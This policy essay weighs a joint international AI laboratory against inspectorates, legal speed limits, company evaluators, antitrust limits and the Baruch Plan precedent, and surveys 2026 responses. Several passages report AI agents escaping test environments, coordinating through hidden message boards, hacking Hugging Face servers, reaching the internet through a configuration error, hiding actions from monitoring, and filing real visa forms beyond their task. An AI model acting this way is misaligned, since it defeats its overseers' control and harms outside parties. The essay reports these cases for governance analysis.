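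According to the post, red lines already have support. Companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define risks they would not accept, and China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development needs a red line. At a 2026 summit in India, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a body like the IAEA, while Anthropic's chief wanted enforced red lines. Few leaders have supported merging the companies as strongly.

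The post also claims that successful agreements usually set rules first and build institutions later, citing the European Union's AI Act and the ozone agreements, which governments strengthened step by step. But the European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024, four months before the EU gave the Act final approval. The IAEA also came before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, beginning work in 1957, eleven years before governments opened the treaty for signature. This strengthens the case for an inspectorate, because governments may not need to agree on every red line before they start one.

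An exclusive laboratory would need inspectors to find forbidden training runs and protect its monopoly, but an inspectorate could do useful work without a laboratory. Belfield likewise treats an IAEA for AI, a non-proliferation agreement and an allied development project as separate institutions, though all three would use control over compute. Governments that set up the inspectorate first would lose little if they never agreed on the laboratory.

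Governments might still want a laboratory later, for two reasons. First, a treaty that only prohibits things offers little to countries with no advanced AI of their own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar problem by promising its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a laboratory that shared medicines and scientific tools could serve the same purpose. Second, members would need a way to decide when to end a long ban. Inspectors can check whether companies have broken the rules, but researchers would have to work out how to control a superintelligence. A safety-only laboratory could begin that research during the ban, and members could let it build more advanced systems if the research succeeded.

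## When private companies move faster than governments can build

Private companies are already quickly building the systems that a joint laboratory would develop or study. Sceptics conclude that a joint laboratory is unaffordable because the companies can outspend it, that it would come too late because the decisive systems will exist before it opens, or that it is unnecessary because the companies deliver the benefits of AI safely. They often don't separate these claims, but each needs different evidence, since a laboratory could be affordable or badly needed and still open too late.

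### Can governments afford to compete?

The European laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would cost €10–12 billion a year, or about $11–14 billion. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta expect to invest $720–740 billion in capital projects in 2026. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts their January forecasts at about $640 billion. They spent $207 billion in the third quarter, compared with $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the laboratory's annual budget every five or six days.

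This comparison exaggerates the gap. Capital spending pays for all kinds of buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses, and the four companies' data centres also run search engines, social networks and other firms' software. A laboratory would need to match only the research budget of one leading developer.

The companies do not say how much of the total they spend on developing models. If it is one-tenth, shared equally among five developers, each would have about $15 billion a year, only slightly more than the European laboratory. If it is half, each would have $73 billion, and the laboratory would need five or six times its budget to match one of them.

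Some companies' spending plans are too large for the European laboratory to match on any assumption. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, intends to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. That is seven or eight times the laboratory's budget for its first three years.

The companies may not be able to keep investing at this rate. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36 billion left over after their investments in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45 billion short in the same quarter of 2026. The market value of the largest technology companies fell by almost $900 billion after they published their results. A government laboratory would need continued support from finance ministers rather than shareholders.

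Money also does not buy computing power immediately, even for the largest customers. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

Cost is therefore a strong objection to a European laboratory that has to lead the field, but a much weaker one to a safety-only laboratory or a project that the United States helps to pay for.

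### Would it open too late?

Governments have taken anything from months to decades to set up joint technical projects. ITER is the slowest of the usual precedents. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea in 1985, the members' agreement took effect in 2007, and the reactor is still unfinished.

| Institution | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | Formal proposal | Start of operations | 10 months |
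| Intelsat | US law creating Comsat, 1962 | Agreement in force, 1964 | 2 years |
| CERN | Lausanne speech, 1949 | Convention in force, 1954 | 4 years 9 months |
| ITER | US–Soviet summit, 1985 | Agreement in force, 2007 | Almost 22 years |

These times are measured from different starting points, and EuroHPC's looks especially short because it excludes the discussions before the formal proposal. If governments proposed a laboratory in December 2026, it would exist by October 2027 at EuroHPC's pace, by the end of 2028 at Intelsat's, and in September 2031 at CERN's. It would then need time to install chips and train a model.

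AI companies work on a much shorter cycle. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's proposals. Tests also go out of date quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded a sharp rise in models' success at apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks over roughly the time it took to set up Intelsat.

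AI now does part of the companies' own research, which may shorten the cycle further. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. This doesn't mean Claude does 80% of the research, because people still have to decide which experiments are worth running. A better measure is how fast the models improve. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times.

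Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says models cannot yet build their successors without people but may be able to "in the near future". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, thinks the danger could increase sharply in 2027 or 2028.

If Coxon is right, a laboratory that took as long to set up as Intelsat did would open at about the decisive moment, with no time to catch up. But these are predictions, and Amodei made his in the month that Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when the company had an interest in making its technology sound powerful. If the change takes ten years longer than predicted, even a laboratory that took as long to set up as CERN did would open in time.

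How much a delay matters also depends on the laboratory's purpose. An exclusive laboratory has to exist before companies build the systems it is meant to monopolise. A safety-only laboratory needs advanced models to study, so it might have been premature a few years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying the risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal about what can go wrong.

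A laboratory founded late could also start from an existing model. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American developers are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the laboratory could download a model about a year behind the leading ones. But if AI keeps speeding up AI research, a year's lag will mean a larger difference in ability than it does now.

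### Do the companies make it unnecessary?

Companies already deliver many of the benefits that advocates promise from a joint laboratory. Scientists and businesses can use very capable models, which investors have paid to build. The claim that companies do this safely is weaker, because in 2026 their own managers decided several times that they could not carry on as planned.

OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During that pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out, and they found previously unknown flaws that let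 them reach the live internet.

Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and paused the general release of new frontier models. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

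The companies did stop, and OpenAI found real faults before it restarted, which a defender could read as proof that self-regulation works. But the pauses lasted 11 days and about six weeks, while Amodei estimates that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to continue, and Google kept releasing models while Anthropic waited.

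More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to support an international slowdown. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and says there is no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, Common Dreams reports.

Amodei believes that competition can improve safety as well as erode it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a "cool dynamic" but objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which makes its rivals race too. He also considers even the best company's practices badly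 inadequate.

The companies' record alone therefore doesn't show that a joint laboratory is unnecessary. It could still be unnecessary if governments can make the companies safe more cheaply.

### A legal speed limit

Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He proposes that the law should slow American developers instead. Under his five principles for legislation:

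- developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it;
- a government agency or licensed auditor would test models, and officials could block dangerous ones;
- independent evaluators would work inside each company;
- a company would have to wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation;
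- more capable models would have to meet stricter safety and security standards.

The waiting period deals directly with recursive self-improvement by giving people time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with an exception for safety research.

The time gained is modest. A 14-day wait can delay each generation of models by at most 14 days, and by less if researchers keep using the previous model in the meantime. Gaining a year would take at least 26 generations, or at least four to six with a wait of 60–90 days.

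Congress would also have to act, and it is unlikely to consider AI legislation before January 2027. Representative Greg Casar, whose bill would ban superintelligence, thinks slowing down is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues instead that the plan would let large companies write rules that keep out smaller ones, and that it leaves open who would control the regulators. Any American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue, which is why Amodei wants to maintain controls on chip exports.

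### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can invite outside evaluators without waiting for a law. Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give them the same kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would check training methods as well as finished models, report incidents, and assess whether the company was following its own safety rules.

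This could give outsiders much of the access that a safety-only laboratory would struggle to obtain. In an encouraging early result, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. But evaluators can only advise. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, and they said they had not verified this.

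Evaluators hired by a company are also unlikely to reassure its competitors. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, describe the AI race as another stag hunt, in which each developer will slow down only if it trusts the others to do the same. They argue that this requires a witness everyone believes. Evaluators who work for the companies and apply limits the companies chose do not meet that standard, and they would be even less convincing to the Chinese government.

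Governments could fix part of this by appointing and paying the evaluators. A joint team from several countries would be even more credible. It would resemble the staff of a safety-only laboratory, but would work in the companies' buildings.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Even if the leading developers all want more time, American competition law makes it hard for them to agree on a slower pace. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. An existing law on cooperative research gives companies that register a joint venture only partial protection, by reducing the damages they risk.

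Amodei asked for a waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The phrase "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the largest companies from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

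Other officials think much useful cooperation is already legal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, has offered to meet any developer with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies exchange technical information about cyberattacks. The policy is a good template for sharing news of a dangerous fault, but it does not settle whether competitors may agree on when to train or release a model.

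Private plaintiffs can sue even if officials do not object. Six days after Amodei's September essay, a plaintiff named Buist sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development. In *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust*, a commentary generated with ChatGPT, Hetzscholdt (2026) says the suit's weakest point is proving that consumers have already been harmed. Even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious.

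A waiting period set by law would avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Governments that founded a joint laboratory could likewise authorise companies to cooperate through it.

### Brundage's plan to build on the companies

Miles Brundage's version of a CERN for AI would use the companies' strengths instead of competing with them. He imagines a small coalition of companies and countries, led by the United States, that gradually becomes the leading developer. Its members would work together first on security, then on safety, and only later on more capable models. Brundage fears that if they pooled their methods first, thieves would probably steal the results.

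In the security stage, members would develop chips and data centres that are very hard to break into. Many companies would like more secure chips, but each has little bargaining power with Nvidia while other customers are queuing to buy. Several companies could share a site where the government provided power and guards, and each could keep its chips separate.

Next, each company's experts would try to make the other companies' models misbehave. Outside scientists would study the most advanced models on site or through special connections, without receiving the weights. Members would agree on common safety rules and ask the public how much risk was acceptable. They would wait until these steps were done to combine their computing power, engineers and trade secrets. Together they would build systems well beyond human ability, and later distribute weaker versions around the world.

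Brundage expects members to commit resources gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its compute, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign contracts that bind them only when enough others have signed, which is how CERN's convention worked.

Brundage thinks the main obstacle to support is the lack of a detailed plan, especially one that fits corporate and national incentives. More detailed plans have appeared since he wrote this around the end of 2024, including Forethought's draft treaty and the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint. No government has adopted them, which suggests that detail matters less than incentives. Brundage's own plan does not say how members would divide the commercial rights to what they build together, which is an important incentive.

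### What would make a company join?

Brundage suggests that companies might see joining a shared project as the safest way to avoid severe regulation or nationalisation, which governments might impose if the public came to see the industry as reckless. This threat was weak in late 2026. Donald Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Companies might also want what governments can offer, such as electricity, protection from foreign spies and permission to cooperate. The cost of data centres could make a shared site more attractive, especially to companies that now invest more cash than they generate. Prestige and a sense of duty might persuade some executives as well.

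The leading company would have the most to lose by sharing its methods. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are usually only a few months apart. Companies that have fallen behind would have more reason to join, since they could learn from others' methods, so the coalition could begin with the developers that have the least to contribute.

Brundage's small, matching steps would help more with compute than with trade secrets. A company can take back its chips if a partner cheats, but it cannot share 1% of a new training method and withdraw it later. Brundage therefore suggests dividing the most valuable discoveries among separate teams, though he admits that too much secrecy could make outsiders distrust the project.

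Directors would also have to justify joining to shareholders. Holland & Knight lists fiduciary duties, trade secrets and liability among the legal risks of agreements to slow down, and merging research programmes would raise the same issues. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh other aims against profit, so it would have more freedom to join than an ordinary company.

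A law that applied to every AI developer would change companies' incentives more than an appeal to goodwill would. If they all had to wait 60–90 days between model generations, the leading company would give up less by spending that time on joint safety research.

### What slower progress would change

If the companies gained the year or two that Amodei wants, a laboratory founded at Intelsat's pace could open before the most dangerous systems existed. Its chips would remain useful for longer, and it would have more time to recruit. A slowdown forced by investors could have similar effects and might also leave more chips and engineers available.

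Slower progress would make a laboratory easier to build, but it would also make one seem less urgent. Parliaments would have time to pass ordinary safety laws, and governments that saw no emergency would be reluctant to spend billions or share control.

Brundage thinks a laboratory would be more useful if its members have not solved the safety problems when it is time to build more capable models. A project with a clear lead could pause development and have its staff work on medical research or other safe applications. The pause could last only until outsiders caught up, so its length would depend on how many capable companies and countries had stayed out.

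Governments can begin the security work Brundage proposes without settling these questions. Whether or not anyone founds a joint laboratory, model weights need better protection, and he wants governments and companies to start working on it.

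## When governments come to see AI as a security threat

Some supporters of a joint laboratory expect a shock to change governments' minds. MacAskill, for example, thinks attitudes could shift quickly if leaders came to expect an intelligence explosion. Governments had a comparable shock in August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Within a year they were discussing an international authority that would own and run the most dangerous nuclear work. This proposed authority is the closest precedent for an exclusive AI laboratory.

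### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the new United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose international controls. A committee under Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, prepared the US position with the help of five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The State Department published their work, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, that March.

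The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same uranium and plants could be used for power or bombs, so if countries ran their own plants, inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the engineers they were watching, and able people would not want the job.

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as producing medical isotopes, under licence. The monopoly would make cheating easier to recognise, because a secret national plant would break the rules whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would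 be warned and would still have the plants on theirs.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch thought it lacked a means of enforcement. In his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, he added that violators would be punished swiftly and that no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working.

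Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building them.

The commission approved a version of Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not act on it without Soviet consent. Talks continued without agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

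Baruch's critics blame his additions for the plan's failure and think a more tactful offer might have succeeded. Acheson thought the argument about the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, however the Security Council voted. But the original report had also required an international body to own nuclear plants, and the Soviet Union still refused this in 1947, when it accepted periodic inspections.

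A simpler explanation is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He ordered a full-scale programme within two weeks of Hiroshima, and his spies had obtained much of the American design. He had little reason to give up the programme to join an authority in which he expected Western countries to outvote him.

The plan might have failed over the order of its steps even if both governments had been sincere. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans refused to disarm first. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Together with Stalin's early start, this makes it doubtful that better diplomacy would have saved the plan.

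### How alarm turns into policy

Fear makes control of a technology more valuable, but a government can seek control in several ways.

| Response | What the government gains | What it needs from other states |
|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | A share in the technology and a view of its partners' work | Money, staff and a lasting agreement |
| National project | Control of its own programme | Nothing, unless it depends on foreign suppliers |
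| Inspection | Warning of what others are doing | Access to their sites |
| Ban | Relief from the danger, if everyone obeys | Obedience, and usually inspection too |

Whether a government cooperates or competes depends partly on what it fears. If it fears the technology itself, an accident in a rival's laboratory is as bad as one at home, so it has a reason to cooperate. A government that mainly fears its rival will want to win. The decision also depends on who is ahead and whether partners could cheat unnoticed.

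A simple model shows how these factors interact. Suppose a government scores winning the race for advanced AI at 10, sharing control at 6, and losing or a disaster at 0. If it works alone, the chance of disaster is *d*, and its chance of winning if there is no disaster is *q*. A national project is then worth *10q(1 − d)*. In a joint laboratory, the chance of disaster is *e*, and there is a chance *c* that a partner secretly builds something better and wins. Joining is then worth *6(1 − e)(1 − c)*. The numbers below are invented.

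| Government | *q* | *d* | *e* | *c* | National project | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, not much alarmed | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Trailing state, not much alarmed | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Leader, alarmed by the technology | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| The same leader, if cheating is hard to see | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

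The trailing state wants to share even when it is not alarmed. The leader becomes willing to share only if it is alarmed, expects shared work to be much safer and can detect cheating. If the leader thinks a joint laboratory would be just as dangerous as a national one, *d* equals *e* and the safety terms cancel out, so alarm does not affect its choice between them. If it thinks both are very dangerous, it may prefer a ban.

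In 1946 the United States was well ahead and feared Soviet cheating. The Soviet Union was behind but confident of catching up, so it also had less reason to share than the trailing state in the table. Cheating is harder to detect with AI in at least one respect, because a hidden team can copy model weights, unlike uranium.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing more than 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Many broke out of their isolated test environments, coordinated through hidden message boards and got into servers at Hugging Face, a New York company whose tools developers use to build AI applications. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* adds that Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported hacking incidents of their own. Another incident that year was a breach of an Australian government portal.

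A less harmful case involved the US government directly. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic itself reported the episode. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

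Existing law did little to make such cases public. Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had broken into.

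### Washington's response

In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary promises. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems, assign a team to check that the monitoring worked, and accept outside audits.

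The companies did not promise to report problems to a regulator. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. They also note that the American government's main AI testing centre has $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million.

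On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose is to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It must report to the president within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

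The task force has focused mostly on incidents. It told developers to disclose them immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior defence department official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during training. Clayton said on television that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)).

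According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force will consider whether the law should require laboratories to report hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. As Lee and Hedlin note, the force is not a regulator, so someone else would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules.

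By December the accord had its first deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire external auditors and form internal monitoring teams by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they would adopt minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps could make the companies more careful, but the companies would still do the development and most of the testing.

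### The 22 leaders and the scientists

The most prominent international response came on 21 September, in the week world leaders gathered at the UN. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had organised. The signatories came from countries including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

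The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region had access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

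The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would make it an inspectorate rather than a laboratory. The declaration is not binding, does not define the thresholds and creates no agency. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it at its launch. India, Japan and South Korea did not sign it either.

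The request for shared expertise and evaluation comes closest to a joint laboratory. A country with no testing institute of its own could send researchers to a shared one. But governments could also meet the request by training people or sharing test results, and the leaders did not say which they wanted.

On 13 October, 463 AI experts from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published an open letter asking developers to keep models with hacking skills disconnected from outside networks by default. They also proposed an international body to standardise safer ways to give such models internet access, record failures and eventually publish them.

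To write those standards, someone would have to test whether containment methods work. The body could do this in its own laboratory, although the signatories did not ask for one. The laboratory would need stronger containment than an ordinary developer does, because it would be testing whether dangerous models could escape. OpenAI's agents escaped during tests, so moving tests to a joint laboratory would not by itself make them safe.

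Others saw less need for a new institution. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. Four days before the letter appeared, EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen said the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

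A request from AI companies' employees is easier to connect with joint research. The employees who petitioned Washington about an international slowdown wanted an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research if it became dangerous. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* stresses that they were not asking for an immediate pause. Some of those tools, such as reliable ways to check what a data centre is doing, need technical work that several governments could fund together.

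| Response | Main request or promise | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | Federal coordination and an incident-reporting process | Recommends policy to the president |
| 22 leaders' declaration | Testing, common standards, and exploring an international institution | Not binding |
| Scientists' letter | Isolation of dangerous models and a body for standards and incident records | A request |

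None of the four asks governments to found a joint laboratory. Even the Future of Life Institute, which in 2024 described a single facility for all frontier training, did not call for one after the UN meetings. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its head, Aguirre (2026), asked each country to introduce licensing, make companies and executives legally liable, and halt the most dangerous development. A national parliament can adopt most of these measures without a treaty.

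### From the declaration to the Paris call

The declaration's organisers met online with leaders from 31 countries on 28 October. Experts from interested states would next discuss possible international mechanisms and ways to make AI safer, according to the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, suggested starting with a pilot programme for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. He compared it to aviation, where investigators study near misses even if nobody is hurt. Nine more countries had signed the declaration by then, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

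On 9 November France announced another declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, which Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also backed. The companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten companies, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

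Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges on assessing risk but said states could monitor models in different ways. A network of national institutes would suit that position better than a joint laboratory with one set of rules.

By December, alarm had led to meetings, promises and plans to share information. A pilot for incident reports is a natural first step because it costs little and governments can leave it whenever they like. It could also help a laboratory later by showing which failures recur across companies and need research. But sharing incident reports would not give governments a share in the models themselves.

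The split between leaders and followers fits the simple model. Most countries that want an international institution have no frontier developer. The United States does have frontier developers, and during the week of the UN meetings Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The United States and China have instead agreed to their own channel for reporting incidents.

The year is weak evidence of how a leading government would act if it became seriously afraid of AI, because Trump dismissed the broader alarm as a "hoax". The incidents embarrassed companies and exposed weak security, but they were too limited to give a president reason to believe that the next training run could make him lose control of the country.

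American security agencies have become more concerned about AI's ability to weaken cryptography. On 2 December, three of them said AI companies had recently made discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but expected criminals and foreign adversaries to acquire similar abilities. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) says the government is working with American AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers to upgrade digital systems faster.

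Discovering a way to break codes can push a government away from a shared laboratory. Until everyone has upgraded their cryptography, the method can be used to attack systems as well as to warn people that they are vulnerable, and telling a dozen partners about it increases the chance of a leak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, thinks some surprise abilities could have terrifying consequences if American firms' closed models did not have a large lead. This supports keeping the lead, but allies whose banks use the same cryptography have an equally good case for being told about the method.

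### A Manhattan Project for AI

If a leading government becomes frightened, it may turn first to a national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body advising Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition is stricter than MacAskill's.

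Under the commission's proposal, Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so private companies would still do most of the work. The defence secretary would give AI equipment the highest priority rating under the rules for national defence production, which would require suppliers to fill those orders first. Commissioner Jacob Helberg argued that China was racing towards AGI and that countries that are first to exploit a new technology can shift the global balance of power.

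The Foundation for American Innovation had used the same wartime comparison in 2023 to describe a proposed project with a different purpose. The government would compel the leading companies to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. It would also build highly secure data centres, cut off from the internet, where the companies would carry out the riskiest training. Outside scientists could study large models there, and federal agencies could train models on their own sensitive data.

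Under this plan, officials would pay for models too powerful for companies to build profitably, including some they suspected were dangerous. They would learn what such models could do years before companies could afford to build them. If a model tried to deceive its makers, it would do so in a sealed building, and the government would have solid evidence for stopping further work. The project might itself build the system everyone feared, but the foundation accepts this risk because it expects AGI to arrive anyway.

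Its proposed budget is now too small. It put the cost of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money and estimated that several billion would be enough to foresee what was coming. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta now invest $24 billion about every eleven days, though not all of it in AI, so a government would have to spend far more to get years ahead of them.

Several of the experts who met at the US Capitol in September 2025 doubted the idea. The original project depended on secrecy, central control and government dominance, whereas private companies in many countries drive AI research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which summarises the discussion, records the view that a state-led effort to build AGI would be infeasible and might backfire. Participants also questioned whether there is a symmetrical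 race, because China's "AI Plus" strategy focuses on spreading existing AI through industry.

Some of this criticism is now out of date. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and the US government has already decided who may use their models, as it did for foreign users in June 2026. But the point about private dominance has become stronger. A government could give the companies orders or money, but it would struggle to replace them.

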